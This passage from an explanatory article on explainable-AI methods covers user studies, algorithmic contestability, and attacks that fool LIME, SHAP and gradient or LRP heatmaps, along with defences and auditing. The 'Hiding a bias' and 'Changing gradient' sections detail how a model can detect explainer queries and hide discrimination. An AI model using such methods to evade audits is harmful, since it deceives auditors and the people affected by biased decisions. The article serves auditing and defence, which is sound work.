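SmoothGrad made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model, whether or not they knew about the shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

Neither user study included LIME or KernelSHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier got a better result with LIME. They trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and showed its predictions to 27 students. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Nobody had told the students about the snow, but it was large, easy to name and present in the photographs they saw, unlike a small tag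 that is missing from the inspected images.

### A fault near a decision is not a wrong decision

Someone who has been refused a bank loan has the narrower question of whether that decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that LIME cannot answer this question, even when the applicant's expectations about the model are correct.

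Suppose LIME reports that asking for a larger loan raises the estimated chance of repayment, although larger loans are harder to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model must be wrong for some input near the applicant's if LIME's surrogate fits the model well enough, meaning that the surrogate's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the loan amount's term in the surrogate.

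But the error may be at a neighbouring input. For example, suppose the model estimates a 30% chance of repayment for a loan of €10,000 and 31% for €11,000, while the true chances are 30% and 28%. The model is wrong only about the larger loan. If the bank requires a 50% chance, it was right to refuse the applicant €10,000 and would have been right to refuse the larger loan too. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, gradients can reveal the same kind of nearby error. They consider a variant of Shapley values even less useful for this purpose, because it depends heavily on predictions far from the applicant.

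They propose other evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards. An applicant might show that the bank used the wrong income, or present relevant facts that the model never received. Disagreement between equally good models is also evidence. If 60 of 100 such models refuse the loan and 40 approve it, at least 40 are wrong whichever answer is right, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. An attribution for one model contains none of this evidence.

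### Hiding a bias from LIME and SHAP

A developer who wants to hide a model's faults can exploit the fact that LIME and KernelSHAP query the model on off-distribution inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decide by race or gender alone for real records. They trained a detector to separate real records from altered ones and send the altered ones to a harmless classifier, which decides by an irrelevant decoy feature.

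An example shows how this can deceive KernelSHAP. Suppose race and the decoy are both 1 in a defendant's record and both 0 in the background row. Suppose the detector recognises every mixture of the two records, because their other columns don't fit together. The score is then 1 for every set of features that includes the decoy and 0 for every other set. The decoy therefore gets a Shapley value of 1 and race gets 0, although race alone determined the real prediction.

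The deception works less well if the defendant's decoy value is 0. Every mixture then scores 0, and only the real record scores 1. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1, so race and the other columns that differ from the background row get equal shares. Slack and colleagues likewise explain SHAP's greater resistance to the deception by completeness, which LIME does not have to satisfy.

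The attack was tested on data about 6,172 defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table gives the share of held-out records for which race or gender no longer ranked first. The last column gives the share for which the classifier built to deceive SHAP made the same prediction as the openly biased one.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same prediction (SHAP attack) |
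|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested | 80% |

The classifiers built to deceive LIME made the same predictions as the biased ones on every record, so hiding the bias did not make them discriminate any less. Those built to deceive SHAP misclassified some real records as SHAP's queries and returned the harmless answer for them, so they discriminated somewhat less consistently.

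The attack depends on how well the detector spots the explainer's queries. Slack and colleagues measured this by the F1 score, which combines missed queries and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. As the detector improved, LIME still ranked race first until the F1 score approached 0.8, then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually. Changing LIME's kernel width made no difference. Classifiers built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, so running both can catch a developer who prepared for only one.

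### Changing gradient and LRP maps

Gradient methods work without masked inputs, but they depend on slopes, which can change abruptly between two inputs with almost the same score. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes to a photograph that changed its heatmap as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Each search took 300 steps and changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

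Such a search relies on how the slopes change, but in a ReLU network the slopes stay constant until they jump. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth curve during the search, then tested the finished image on the original network. For one photograph of a truck, the altered maps highlighted a cloud above the truck, while the network still classified the image as a truck.

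On 512 ImageNet photographs, the attacks changed maps from gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients far more than random noise of the same strength did. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate. Even without an attack, random noise left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in place, though the maps kept their overall shape.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and produced heatmaps of their choice. Write h for the heatmap, g for the network's outputs, x for the photograph and x̃ for its altered copy. They minimised

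‖h(x̃) − target‖² + γ · ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²,

where γ sets how strictly the outputs must stay the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. The attack worked on six methods, including Integrated Gradients, guided back-propagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule. They tested 100 photographs per method on VGG-16, and the predicted class never changed. The median change in the outputs was around 0.001.

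Someone who supplies the input and knows the network can use these attacks. A developer can instead alter the network itself, as Heo, Joo and Moon did in 2019. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) cites their work as evidence that saliency maps can be manipulated this way. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) also changed a model's explanations while keeping its predictions on real data.

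Two models can agree on all real data and differ elsewhere, so a developer can change a model's gradients without changing its predictions on real data. For example, if x1 and x2 are equal in every real record, replacing the score x1 with x2 changes no real prediction, but it changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The new gradient is correct for the new function, so checking the calculation would not reveal the deception. Photographs contain many similar redundancies because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

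### Defences

One defence for LIME and SHAP is to query the model only on realistic records. The results of Slack and colleagues support this, since their attack failed when the detector could not tell altered records from real ones. Exact conditional SHAP values would resist both kinds of altered model, because they depend only on predictions for real data. In practice they are calculated from estimated records, and a new detector could learn any remaining difference between these and real ones. Conditional SHAP values also may not distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses a postcode that reveals it.

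Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS attack with nearly identical results, then combined LIME and SHAP by multiplying each feature's two attributions. The accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then fell more gradually than LIME's. But they tested the combination only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP alone, and acknowledge that a fair test needs a detector built for the combination. Multiplication also loses the direction of an effect, because two negative attributions have a positive product.

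For gradient and LRP maps, Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the explanation:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)).

When z rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of the softplus curve with β = 1 rises only from 0.498 to 0.502. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that a smaller β lowers the limit on how much a gradient map can change between nearby inputs with the same score.

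In their experiments, smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated photographs. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but these attacks were much less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but it needs 10 to 50 passes instead of one.

Smoothing makes the map less faithful, because it no longer describes exactly the network in use. In the running example, the smoothed map gives each feature a slope of 0.27 at the input (1, 1), where the real slope is 0. Smoothing also cannot protect against a model whose developer replaced x1 with x2, because that model is linear and has no jumps to smooth. The most stable map is not always the best one either. Nielsen and colleagues want explanations to stay the same under harmless changes to the input but to change clearly when an attack alters the prediction.

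### What an auditor can establish

An auditor who sees only outputs can still find discrimination by comparing decisions on real records. The COMPAS classifier that fooled LIME rated defendants as high-risk exactly when they were African-American, so counting its predictions by race would have revealed the discrimination without an explanation method. If the developer is honest, the auditor can also confirm a suspected shortcut by editing inputs, as with the copyright notice.

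The cause of a disparity is harder to establish when the developer may be dishonest. To separate the effect of race from the effect of correlated columns, the auditor has to change race alone, and the model may be built to detect the altered record and respond differently. A harmless-looking explanation from LIME or SHAP is then no evidence of fairness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that a developer can disguise an unfair model even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

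Explanations supplied by the company are even weaker evidence. Bordt, Raidl and colleagues (2022) point out that the provider and recipient of an explanation usually have opposing interests, so the provider may manipulate it. In AlgorithmWatch's *“Explainable AI” doesn't work for online services*, the researchers Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compare such a provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. One rejected guest cannot disprove the excuse, but an auditor who observes many guests can check whether others got in with the same shoes.

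White-box access lets an auditor choose the method, baseline and smoothing instead of accepting the company's choices. The auditor can also look for a component that treats altered records differently, such as the separate detector that Slack and colleagues used. That behavior would be harder to find if the developer had trained a single network to imitate the whole system.

An auditor who has the weights can compute the exact gradient at any input, which shows how the score responds to tiny changes there. The model can still be unfair, because the developer may have chosen the weights to produce a harmless-looking gradient. The auditor also needs evidence that the inspected network is the one in use, and could, for example, check that both give the same outputs on new real records.
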